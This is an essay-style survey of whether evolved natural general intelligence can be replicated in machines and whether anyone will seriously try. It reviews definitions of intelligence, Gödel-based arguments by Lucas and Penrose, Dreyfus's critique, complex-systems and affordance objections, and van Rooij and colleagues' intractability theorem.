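# Whether evolved natural intelligence can be replicated artificially, and whether anyone will seriously attempt it

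## What it would mean to replicate natural intelligence

Natural general intelligence is the evolved ability of humans, and to a lesser degree of some other animals such as crows and octopuses, to solve many kinds of problems, including problems that are new to them. Since the first digital computers, people have debated whether they could reproduce this ability in a machine. Some doubters think it is too hard to reproduce, while others, for largely unrelated reasons, think nobody will seriously try. Both claims are ambiguous because "reproduce", "hard" and even "intelligence" have several meanings, and an argument that works under one meaning may fail under another.

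People have wanted to replicate intelligence in machines for about as long as computers have existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years, a computer with a store of about 10^9 binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months to work on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be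 made to simulate it". Historians usually date the field of artificial intelligence from the workshop that followed in 1956. The group wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory, but thought the main obstacle was their own inability to write programs that made full use of them. They thought one summer might bring a significant advance.

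### The ability in question

Skill at a task, however great, is a poor sign of general intelligence. *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI theorists Legg and Hutter (2007), gives the example of chess. If someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), explains why so many people mistook skill at chess for a sign of general intelligence in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a human who plays it well must have used some general capacity to learn it, and that capacity would have served for many other things. A machine can reach the same skill without that capacity, and in Chollet's view the intelligence behind Deep Blue's play belonged to its engineers.

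The relevant measure is therefore how far problem solving carries over to new situations, which Chollet divides into grades. A program that has learned from labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs shows local generalization when it sorts photographs it has not seen before. A robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would show broad generalization, since it would have to handle situations across a whole domain that its makers had not foreseen. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. In 2019 Chollet counted living things as the only examples of it. He adds that even human generality is limited to the kinds of task that fit within human experience. Still, people today handle situations that none of their ancestors faced, and evolution cannot have fitted them for each one individually. A narrow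 system, by contrast, is built or trained by people for a single task or a small family of tasks.

### Two formal definitions

Legg and Hutter boiled down dozens of existing definitions to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into mathematics. An agent, written π, sends actions to an environment, written μ, and the environment returns observations and a numerical reward. The agent's score in that environment, V, is the total reward it can expect to collect, with a ceiling of 1. Its universal intelligence is the sum of its scores over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, each with its own weight:

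$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 on an intelligence test answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

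Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in the others. A crude program that only keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation would score higher.

The measure has its own problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them, an important objection because the weights determine how agents rank. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that K cannot be calculated exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter are also unsure how well a human would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and they wonder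 whether some learning algorithms might score higher. If so, a machine could beat a person on Υ and still be a poor replica of natural intelligence.

Chollet argues that skill at any given task reveals little about a system's ability to generalize, because a developer can raise that skill as high as they like with unlimited data or enough built-in knowledge. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Researchers call part of this idea sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level. *On the universal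 definition of intelligence* (2026) describes the same intuition in schools, where people more often call a student gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts.

The initial knowledge matters because humans do not start blank. Chollet says evolution gave them a small amount: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, a sense of small numbers, and basic geometry. Humans share most of this with other primates. A fair comparison would give the machine the same knowledge and no more, and he designed a set of abstract puzzles called ARC on that principle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. That concern about the test seems right, but it weakens the definition less, since Chollet offers it as useful and not as the only true one.

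The same machine can count as highly intelligent under one of these definitions and not under the other. A system that performs well at nearly everything after training on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes would score high under Legg and Hutter's formula, which does not adjust for the amount of training. It would score much lower under Chollet's definition, which heavily discounts skill that depends on so much training.

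Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, has the same problem. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts the definitions of AGI into four families and finds none of them workable by itself. The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, adds that people now confuse generality with level of ability, though a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first chatbots of the current kind were general but barely articulate. OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that its model Astra may have brought AGI is therefore hard to assess until someone specifies a definition.

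### Function, mechanism and process

Replicating natural intelligence by function means building a machine that does what natural intelligence does, by whatever means. The Wright brothers' aeroplane replicated bird flight in this sense. It flew without flapping its wings, and nobody could have used it to predict anything about birds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*, the cognitive scientist Nicholas Cassimatis argues that a project to match every detail of bird flight might have delayed the aeroplane by decades. AI has already replicated a small part of what natural intelligence does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that leading AI systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, though this result does not explain how a mathematician's brain does the same work.

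Replication by mechanism means building a machine that works the way the mind or brain works. A model can copy some of the mechanism without being able to do most of what the mind does. Cassimatis cites the psychologist John Anderson's computer models of people solving algebra problems, which helped confirm that parts of the models correspond to identifiable mechanisms in the brain. Anderson himself says they covered only problems with a fixed sequence of steps, not those where a person has to work out what to do.

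Replication by process means rerunning something like the evolution that first produced intelligence. Turing sketched a version in which an experimenter would build a program resembling a child's mind, educate it, and keep trying variants. The structure of the child machine would correspond to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it, rather than relying on random mutations.

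An argument for impossibility may rule out only one of these kinds of replication. Suppose the brain is a continuous system whose exact behaviour no digital computer can follow. Turing accepted that a digital computer could not predict the exact answers of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities instead of digits. But if someone asked for the value of π, the digital computer could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. So the argument rules out copying the brain's mechanism exactly on a digital computer, but not replicating its function. Or suppose nobody ever understands how nerve cells produce thought. That would stop anyone who wants to design a machine on the brain's principles, but natural selection works without a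 theory of the brain, and so would a search modelled on it. If rerunning evolution needs more computation than the world will ever have, then replicating the process is impossible, but an engineer with a better design is unaffected.

A sufficiently faithful copy of the brain's mechanism would also do what the brain does, and so would the product of a successful rerun of evolution. Proving that the brain's function cannot be replicated would therefore rule out replicating its mechanism or the process that produced it, but proving that either of those cannot be replicated would not rule out replicating function. Sceptics who want to show that natural intelligence cannot be replicated in any of these senses need the argument against function, which is the hardest to make.

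Some people will reply that a machine which performs like a human through very different processes has only imitated intelligence. Turing considered a related objection, which he called very strong, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and yet be so unlike a man that it fails his test. He answered that nobody need worry about this if a machine does pass. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes a continuing disagreement over whether AGI has to involve human-like processes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the requirement. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield thinks that lessons from human cognition will yield more useful systems, but someone could accept this advice about method and still judge the result by function alone.

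### Neural networks, training and FLOP

Most current work uses neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and its layout loosely imitates nerve cells. It is made of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes an output to other units. The idea is old enough that the Dartmouth proposal had a heading for "neuron nets".

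Training sets the network's weights. Typically, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with other examples an enormous number of times. Nobody programs the resulting skill by hand, and the engineers may not know how the finished network does what it does. Turing predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it.

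A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a passage of text. Predicting well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Developers first pre-train the model on very large amounts of data, which according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) produces a "base model" with general background knowledge. They then fine-tune it on selected feedback and specialised data. The 2026 edition attributes a growing share of recent progress to work done after pre-training, including methods that let a model use more computation on each answer.

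The unit for this computation is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. A person doing one operation a second would need over two hundred million times the age of the universe to do that many.

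### What the two doubts claim

"Too hard" can mean impossible in principle, so that no machine of any size or speed could replicate natural intelligence. A single working example would disprove this claim. Turing was asking about possibility in principle when he said his question was about imaginable computers, not the ones then in operation.

The claim that natural intelligence can't be replicated can also mean that replication is possible but infeasible, because it takes more resources than anyone has or will get. McCarthy and colleagues noted that if a machine can check whether a proposed answer is right, it can solve the problem by trying all possible answers in order, but they dismissed this method as inefficient. Turing counted the ways of filling a hundred sheets of paper with digits, at fifty lines of thirty digits each, and got 10^150,000. A very large training run takes 10^26 operations,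 which is far too few to search through that many possibilities. But a claim of infeasibility always depends on the method and the date, since a better method can reduce the resources needed and more computers can increase the resources available. Anyone who makes the claim should therefore estimate both the resources needed and the resources available.

"Too hard" may also mean only that replication would be slow, and anyone who says it will take a century has conceded that it can happen. Turing described a job that was long in this way, though he wanted a quicker method. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might program the imitation game by hand if they threw nothing away. That comes to about 1.1 billion digits, close to the most he thought the game would need.

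The claim that no one will try covers every group with the means to make an attempt, now or in the future, so one serious attempt refutes it. On a reasonable reading, an attempt is serious if the group aims at general ability rather than a narrow product and commits resources on roughly the scale the task plausibly needs. The Dartmouth summer project had the aim but not the resources. Doubt that anyone would try once had some basis in the field's social attitudes. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, a low point for the field, if you talked about building real thinking machines "people thought you were a nutcase". An attempt also refutes the claim only for the kind of replication it pursues. If a company spends billions trying to replicate the function of natural intelligence, that does not show that anyone will rerun evolution, nor is the spending evidence that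 replicating the function is achievable.

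## The view that no machine can have general intelligence

Several philosophers, mathematicians and biologists have argued that no machine can have the kind of intelligence that evolved naturally. If they are right, any attempt to replicate it will fail, whatever its budget. They mostly use "machine" to mean a digital computer, or anything a digital computer could simulate, so they can accept that the brain is a physical organ and still deny that computation can do what the brain does.

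### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence that amounts to "The system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved that sentence, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts the sentence, and the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its Gödel sentence, and the sentence is true because that is what it states.

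The philosopher Lucas (1961) used Gödel's theorem to argue, in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, that a person can do something no machine can. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it can perform only a definite number of kinds of operation and start from a definite number of assumptions. Someone with enough time and paper could write these down as rules and axioms, and every run of the machine would then correspond to a proof. The truths of arithmetic that the machine can produce are therefore the theorems of some formal system. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can never produce as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. The same argument applies to any other machine.

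Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. A program that adds Gödel sentences endlessly has the same limitation, because a finite rule has to specify the list, and a mind can use that rule to find a sentence the list leaves out. Turing had objected that a person can outdo only one machine at a time in this way, never all of them at once. Lucas replies that one at a time is enough, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to name a single machine that does everything a mind can do.

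The weak point is the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's proof shows only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that too. To assert the sentence outright, someone has to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher Chalmers (1995) supposes that some sound formal system F, meaning one that proves only truths, does capture human reasoning. F might be as complicated as the brain, and there is no reason to think that people could look at such a system and tell whether it was consistent. If they couldn't, they would be no more able than Lucas's machine to assert their own system's Gödel sentence outright.

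Other critics applied the same reasoning to Lucas himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives C. H. Whiteley's sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can consistently assert it, but that does not show that they have a different kind of mind from Lucas.

Lucas anticipated the difficulty about consistency. He says that people do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas a truly inconsistent system would assert anything at all. He adds that a mind can argue informally for its own consistency, and must assume it in order to think at all. This reply seems too weak, because his argument requires the mind to know that it is consistent, not just to assume it.

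The physicist Roger Penrose offered a version in his book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that does not require anyone to inspect F. Penrose (1996) restates it as the reasoning of an idealized mathematician. Suppose F contains every method of proof open to humans, so that in this sense the mathematician "is" F. Mathematicians trust their methods of proof, so F must be sound. Let F′ be F with the added statement "I am F". Then F′ must also be sound, so its Gödel sentence is true, but F′ cannot prove it. Yet the mathematician has just shown that the sentence is true using only F's methods and the supposition that he is F, which is all that F′ contains. He is therefore not F, and the same reasoning rules out any other system he might consider.

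Chalmers found no obvious flaw in the structure and traced the trouble to the premise that reasoners know they are sound. He builds a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". In symbols, with B(G) for "the reasoner believes G",

$$G \leftrightarrow \neg B(G)$$

A reasoner who believed G would believe that he believed it, but believing G also means believing that he does not. He can follow this argument himself, so he knows that if he is consistent, he does not believe G. If he is also certain that he is consistent, he concludes that he does not believe G. That conclusion is G itself, so he now believes G and has contradicted himself. The argument does not assume that the reasoner is a computer. Any kind of mind that is certain of its own consistency will contradict itself in the same way, so the contradiction that Penrose derives is not evidence against computation in particular.

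Penrose answers that the paradox depends on letting the reasoner judge sentences of every kind. He restricts his mathematician to claims that some specified computation will never stop. G is not such a claim, so the paradox does not arise. The logicians who have examined Penrose's own argument think it does not survive this restriction. Shapiro writes in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument* that it seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes its premises inconsistent. He adds that the usual ways of restricting that notion either invalidate the reasoning or introduce further presuppositions. The philosopher Peter Koellner built a formal system in which truth can apply to statements about truth, as Penrose requires. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), he proves that Penrose's argument is invalid in that system.

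Gödel claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. He held that his theorems show that either no machine can match the idealized human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical truths that even this idealized mind can never prove (Koellner, 2018, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*). He believed the first but did not think he could prove it. His theorems do not rule out a machine that produces exactly the mathematics that humans can produce, provided that humans can never prove that everything it produces is correct.

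Penrose accepts that such a machine is logically possible but finds it far-fetched, partly on evolutionary grounds. The algorithm would have to deal correctly with very subtle mathematics, and he doubts that natural selection would have produced it, because such mathematics played no part in the survival of our remote ancestors. He thinks selection favoured a general capacity for understanding that is not computational. But selection could also have favoured a computational general capacity that turned out to be useful for mathematics much later, so the evolutionary history fits both accounts.

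The human mind in all these proofs is also unlike a real one. To be generous to the other side, Koellner grants it knowledge of every truth of elementary logic, most of which contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. But natural general intelligence belongs to actual people, who produce only a finite amount in a lifetime.

If the argument worked, it would count against replicating function as well as mechanism. *Shadows of the Mind*, a review of Penrose's book in the London Review of Books, concludes that in that case no computer could reproduce even the relation between a human brain's inputs and outputs. Yet the shortfall might be tiny. Lucas allows that people can build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour, and that machines will outdo humans in most of arithmetic. His view is therefore compatible with the report in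 Collas (2026), *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that language models have begun to refute long-standing conjectures. A machine could fail to prove its own Gödel sentence and still solve as many kinds of problem as a person does.

Lucas goes further near the end of his paper, conceding that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might stop being predictable and begin to have "a mind of its own". He would then refuse to call it a machine, because its behaviour would no longer follow from the workings of its parts. But what he calls it does not affect whether engineers could build a general intelligence, and he allows that they might.

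Lucas and Penrose also bring in consciousness. Lucas explains the mind's supposed advantage by saying that a conscious being can reflect on itself without an extra part, while a machine that takes its own performance into account becomes a different machine. According to Plus Magazine, Penrose's book treats mind, consciousness, thinking and intelligence largely as synonyms. Penrose then looks for the source of consciousness in quantum processes inside microtubules, tiny tubes within cells. Chalmers distinguishes what it takes to simulate the brain's behaviour, to produce conscious awareness and to explain that awareness. A computer might simulate the behaviour without producing awareness. He also points out that if it is mysterious how a computation could give rise to experience, it is just as mysterious how a quantum process in a microtubule could.

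### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), revised twenty years later as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day, whose programs consisted of facts and rules that programmers had written out in symbols. He thought expert skill did not work this way. A learner driver may follow a rule about the speed at which to change gear, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car and usually cannot state a rule. Dreyfus saw no reason to suppose that the experienced driver was still following the old rule unconsciously.

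Dreyfus's deeper objection concerned relevance. Any situation contains endlessly many facts, and a program has to pick out the few that matter. If it does so by a rule, it needs another rule to determine when that one applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that humans escape this regress because they never encounter the facts as neutral. They have bodies, needs and a lifetime of familiarity with their surroundings, so a chair already looks like something to sit on and a raised voice sounds like trouble. He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had described everyday experience in these terms.

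This was a very good forecast about hand-written programs. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project to write out common sense as explicit statements. After decades of work and millions of statements, it had not produced anything like general intelligence.

Turing had already addressed a short version of the argument in 1950. Nobody can write a rule of conduct for every circumstance, such as a driver seeing red and green traffic lights at once, but it does not follow that no laws govern what the driver does. A neural network that has learned to drive follows rules of arithmetic, none of which are about traffic lights. So a computer can have a skill without containing a description of it, and the part of Dreyfus's case that depends on explicit rules does not apply to such a computer.

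Dreyfus changed his argument to deal with neural networks. Any set of examples fits many different generalizations, so a network may learn one that no human would have learned, and do badly when the situation changes. He argued in the revised edition that to generalize as people do, a network would have to share their sense of what matters, which would require something like their needs, feelings and bodies.

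Unlike Gödel's theorem, the claim that intelligence requires a body can be checked against evidence. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," a reader seems to need some acquaintance with objects and containers to know that "it" means the trophy. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentences in 2011, partly because he expected statistical tricks to fail on it. By 2019 several language models, which have no bodies, were scoring above 90 per cent. The people who wrote the training text did have bodies, and the models may have picked up a sense of relevance from them second-hand. In that case, embodiment would have been important to how the skill developed, but the machine itself would not need a body.

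It is easier to learn to read sentences from text than to learn to plumb a bathroom from it, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun still argues that machines must learn from the physical world. But this is a claim about the kind of training machines need, and a robot could have that training. Dreyfus therefore has a strong case against replicating function by writing rules and a much weaker one against replicating it by training. His account of the body might even help people who are trying to replicate mechanism.

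His appeal to experience also has a gap. Experts are not aware of following rules, but the processing that produces their skill is mostly unconscious, so they cannot tell by introspection whether it is computational.

### Brains as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Landgrebe and Smith claim to have a mathematical proof that AGI, which they define as an AI that could equal or exceed human intelligence, is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book is a second edition and keeps the core argument of the first (2022). Their first premise is that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which is a complex dynamic system. Their second is that nobody can mathematically model such a system in a way that lets it run inside a computer.

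A complex dynamic system, in this sense, has many parts that affect one another, exchanges energy with its surroundings and keeps changing its behavior. The weather is the usual example. Physicists can write equations for a few planets and compute where they will be in a thousand years, but nobody can do the same for a living brain. Landgrebe and Smith argue that statistical learning doesn't get around this problem, even though it needs no equations for the brain. It works only if the examples it learns from are representative of what comes later, and they say a system that keeps changing doesn't provide such examples. They apply this to conversation, arguing that what someone says next depends on the setting and the speakers' whole history, so no collection of past conversations is a fair sample of future ones.

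Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that a machine can match what a system does only by modelling that system. The aeroplane is the familiar counterexample, but children are a better one because they match the function in question. A child learns to hold a conversation without any mathematical model of the brains around her. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that she manages it because she is a complex system herself. That may be true, but they would then need to show that only a complex system of the brain's kind can do it, which is the point in dispute.

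The point about unrepresentative examples is more serious, because trained systems often do get worse when conditions differ from those in training. People do too, if usually less. How much worse a machine gets is something to measure, and it may improve with more varied training or a better method of learning, so the point supports an expectation of errors more than a proof of impossibility. (A theorem that learning human-like behaviour from examples is computationally intractable is a different matter, since it concerns cost.)

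Even as an objection to copying the brain, the argument proves less than it seems to. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year, but it can produce realistic weather for that time of year. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon diverge from the person it copied and still be as intelligent as that person. Turing made the same point with his example of the differential analyser. Landgrebe and Smith can reasonably claim only that nobody will predict a particular brain in detail. That would rule out an exact replica of the mechanism, but a rougher one might be good enough.

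Smith also told the University at Buffalo, for *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. He plainly does not expect one. But "never" is too strong a word for barriers that new mathematics could remove, because they apply only to people using present methods.

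### Uses that nobody can list

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, makes the argument that bears most directly on evolution. It describes general intelligence as an ability to find and exploit new affordances. An affordance is something that an object or situation allows an agent to do, given what the agent wants. Kauffman has long used the example of an engine block, which belongs in a car but can also be used to hold down papers or crack open a coconut on one of its corners.

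Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that AGI is out of reach for as long as AI research remains algorithmic. An engine block, for example, seems to have no definite number of uses, because its uses depend on what else is around and on what somebody is trying to do. Nobody can work out the next use from the previous ones, and the three conclude that nobody can list the uses in advance. They argue that an algorithm can operate only on possibilities its makers defined beforehand, so it cannot find a use outside them. Organisms can, because they build and maintain themselves and so have goals of their own, which make things in the world useful or dangerous to them.

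It is quite plausible that nobody can list all the uses of an object, but it doesn't follow that an algorithm can't find new ones. Gödel's theorem implies that no algorithm can list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else, yet a simple program can keep finding new truths forever. Nor does a program need a stored list of uses, which people don't have either. A program that can represent an engine block's weight, shape and hardness, and work out what happens when a coconut strikes a hard edge, can discover that the block will crack coconuts.

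Roli and his co-authors could reply that the problem remains, because weight, shape and hardness are then the fixed list, and some use will eventually depend on a property that the program cannot represent. That may be true of a program whose categories a person wrote by hand, but a trained network forms many of its categories during training, and one that keeps learning can form more. Its sensors and its procedure for adjusting its weights are fixed, but humans have fixed sense organs too, and they discovered radio waves by building instruments. The contrast between organisms and algorithms holds only if organisms perform some operation that no algorithm could perform or approximate, and the engine block example does not provide one.

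In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Jaeger and four colleagues tried to say what the operation is. They argue that an algorithm works in a "small world" where someone has already defined the problem. An organism lives in a "large world" where most problems are vague, and it has to pick out what is relevant before it can solve anything. They hold that it can do this because it must keep itself alive, and that the process is not computational. Their argument is close to Dreyfus's, but it draws on biology instead of Heidegger, and it has a similar difficulty. Having to stay alive explains why an organism cares about some things more than others, but not why a machine with goals that people gave it could not become equally good at telling what matters to those goals.

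The biologist Michael Levin raises a different objection in his essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* (2025). He agrees that the formal idea of an algorithm does not capture everything about a living thing, but he thinks it does not capture everything about actual machines either. If he is right, a limit on the formal model does not necessarily apply to a physical robot that acts in the world and changes as a result.

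Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman mostly take care to discuss agency rather than consciousness, but having goals of one's own is also different from being able to solve problems. A machine with no goals of its own could still, if asked, find a use for an engine block that nobody had thought of. Their argument against replicating function is therefore incomplete. It has more force against replicating the process, because they also claim that evolution needs organisms with agency to keep producing radically new things. If they are right, a simulation of evolution whose creatures are ordinary programs should eventually stop producing such things. Researchers in artificial evolution can test this.

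## The view that the task is computationally infeasible

Someone can accept that a machine could think and still doubt that anyone could build one. On this view, the right program exists, but finding it would take more computation than the world will ever have. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers, claim to have proved a version of this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They assume throughout that human thought is a form of computation, but they deny that anyone can build in practice what is possible in principle.

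### Problems that grow too fast

Suppose you want to sort some parcels into two piles of exactly equal weight. You can check a proposed split by adding up the weights in each pile. Finding an equal split may be much harder. Each parcel can go in either pile, so there are 2^n ways to place n parcels, and each extra parcel doubles the number.

In *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, Van Rooij (2015) calculates how this kind of growth affects a computer that performs a thousand steps a second. A method that takes 2^n steps needs about a second when n is 10, 12 days when n is 30, and 35 millennia when n is 50. A computer a million times as fast can handle only twenty more parcels in the same time, because each parcel doubles the work and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. The 10^26 operations of a very large training run would be enough for only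 about 86 parcels. By contrast, a method that took n^3 steps would handle 50 parcels in about two minutes on the original computer.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. Such methods are called polynomial. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial method can check a proposed solution, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for it would give one for every problem in NP. The parcel problem is NP-hard when the weights can have many digits, and so are thousands of problems in scheduling, route planning and circuit design. Nobody has found a polynomial method for any of them in over fifty years. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

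Researchers normally use a reduction to show that a new problem is intractable. A reduction is a proof that any fast method for solving the new problem could also be used to quickly solve another problem already known to be intractable.

### The AI-by-Learning theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and their co-authors imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI that behaves like a human by training it on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Both are written as strings of bits, with n bits describing the situation. The examples come from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair turns up.

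Ingenia has much better conditions than any real engineer. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia can freely use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The finished program can be at most K bits long, a limit that represents the computer's memory, but a suitable program within that limit is guaranteed to exist.

Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A that behaves slightly more like a human than random choice would. Call a behaviour acceptable if humans might show it in the given situation, and let c be the probability that a random choice among all possible behaviours is acceptable. For situations drawn from D, A has to satisfy

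$$P(A \text{ behaves acceptably}) \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

The margin ε(n) can be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than some power of n, for example 1/n^2. Suppose every situation has two possible behaviours and only one is human. With n at 100 and a margin of 1/n^2, the program needs to be right 50.01 per cent of the time. The learning method can fail to find such a program on nearly every attempt, as long as its chance of success, δ(n), also shrinks no faster than a power of n.

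The reduction uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The examples are strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and the problem is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does more than negligibly better than tossing a coin. The two cases are very different but hard to distinguish, because labels that look random may still come from a short program that nobody has found. There are more than 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is the length of about twelve typed characters.

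Now suppose that Ingenia has a polynomial method, M, for AI-by-Learning. Given any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, Ingenia treats its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, sets K equal to k, and runs M on the examples. Ingenia then tests the program that M returns on fresh examples, counts how often it is right, repeats the whole process many times, and keeps the program that scored best. If that program clearly does better than chance, Ingenia answers that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does.

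This procedure almost always gives the right answer. If no program of k bits can beat chance, M cannot return one. If a perfect program exists, each run of M has some chance of returning a program that beats a coin toss, so enough runs will almost certainly produce one. If that chance is one in ten thousand, for example, the chance that a hundred thousand runs all fail is about one in 22,000. It might take several billion fresh examples to tell 50.01 per cent accuracy from 50 per cent, but the numbers of runs and examples grow only as powers of n, so the procedure takes polynomial time. Perfect-vs-Chance would then be tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

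The theorem depends on the conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, even ones that make random choices. It describes how the required computation grows with n, but doesn't give a value of n at which it becomes infeasible. Van Rooij and her co-authors accept that AI-by-Learning may be solvable for very simple situations. Ingenia learns only from examples of behaviour, so the theorem doesn't cover an engineer who also examines the brain that produced them.

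### Existing systems as decoys

Real developers have to finish within months or years, so they either use tractable methods or stop an intractable one early. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resulting systems necessarily fail even Ingenia's very weak test and behave wrongly in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They call such systems "decoys". They think it astronomically unlikely that anyone will produce something like a human mind in the next few decades, or even one of its general capacities, such as language or reasoning. They argue that building the capacities separately would not help, because a fast way to build the parts and join them would also be a fast way to build the whole.

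They know that this conflicts with many people's experience of AI. They argue that people do not test the systems hard enough, and that the likeness to humans disappears under more rigorous tests.

In 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the argument for an audience of psychologists in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. Some psychologists want to use AI systems in place of human participants, or as theories of how the mind works, and van Rooij and Guest warn that a decoy is unsuitable for either purpose. They write that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The theorem does not support such a specific claim, because it gives neither the size of the situations that humans handle nor the number of steps needed for a given size.

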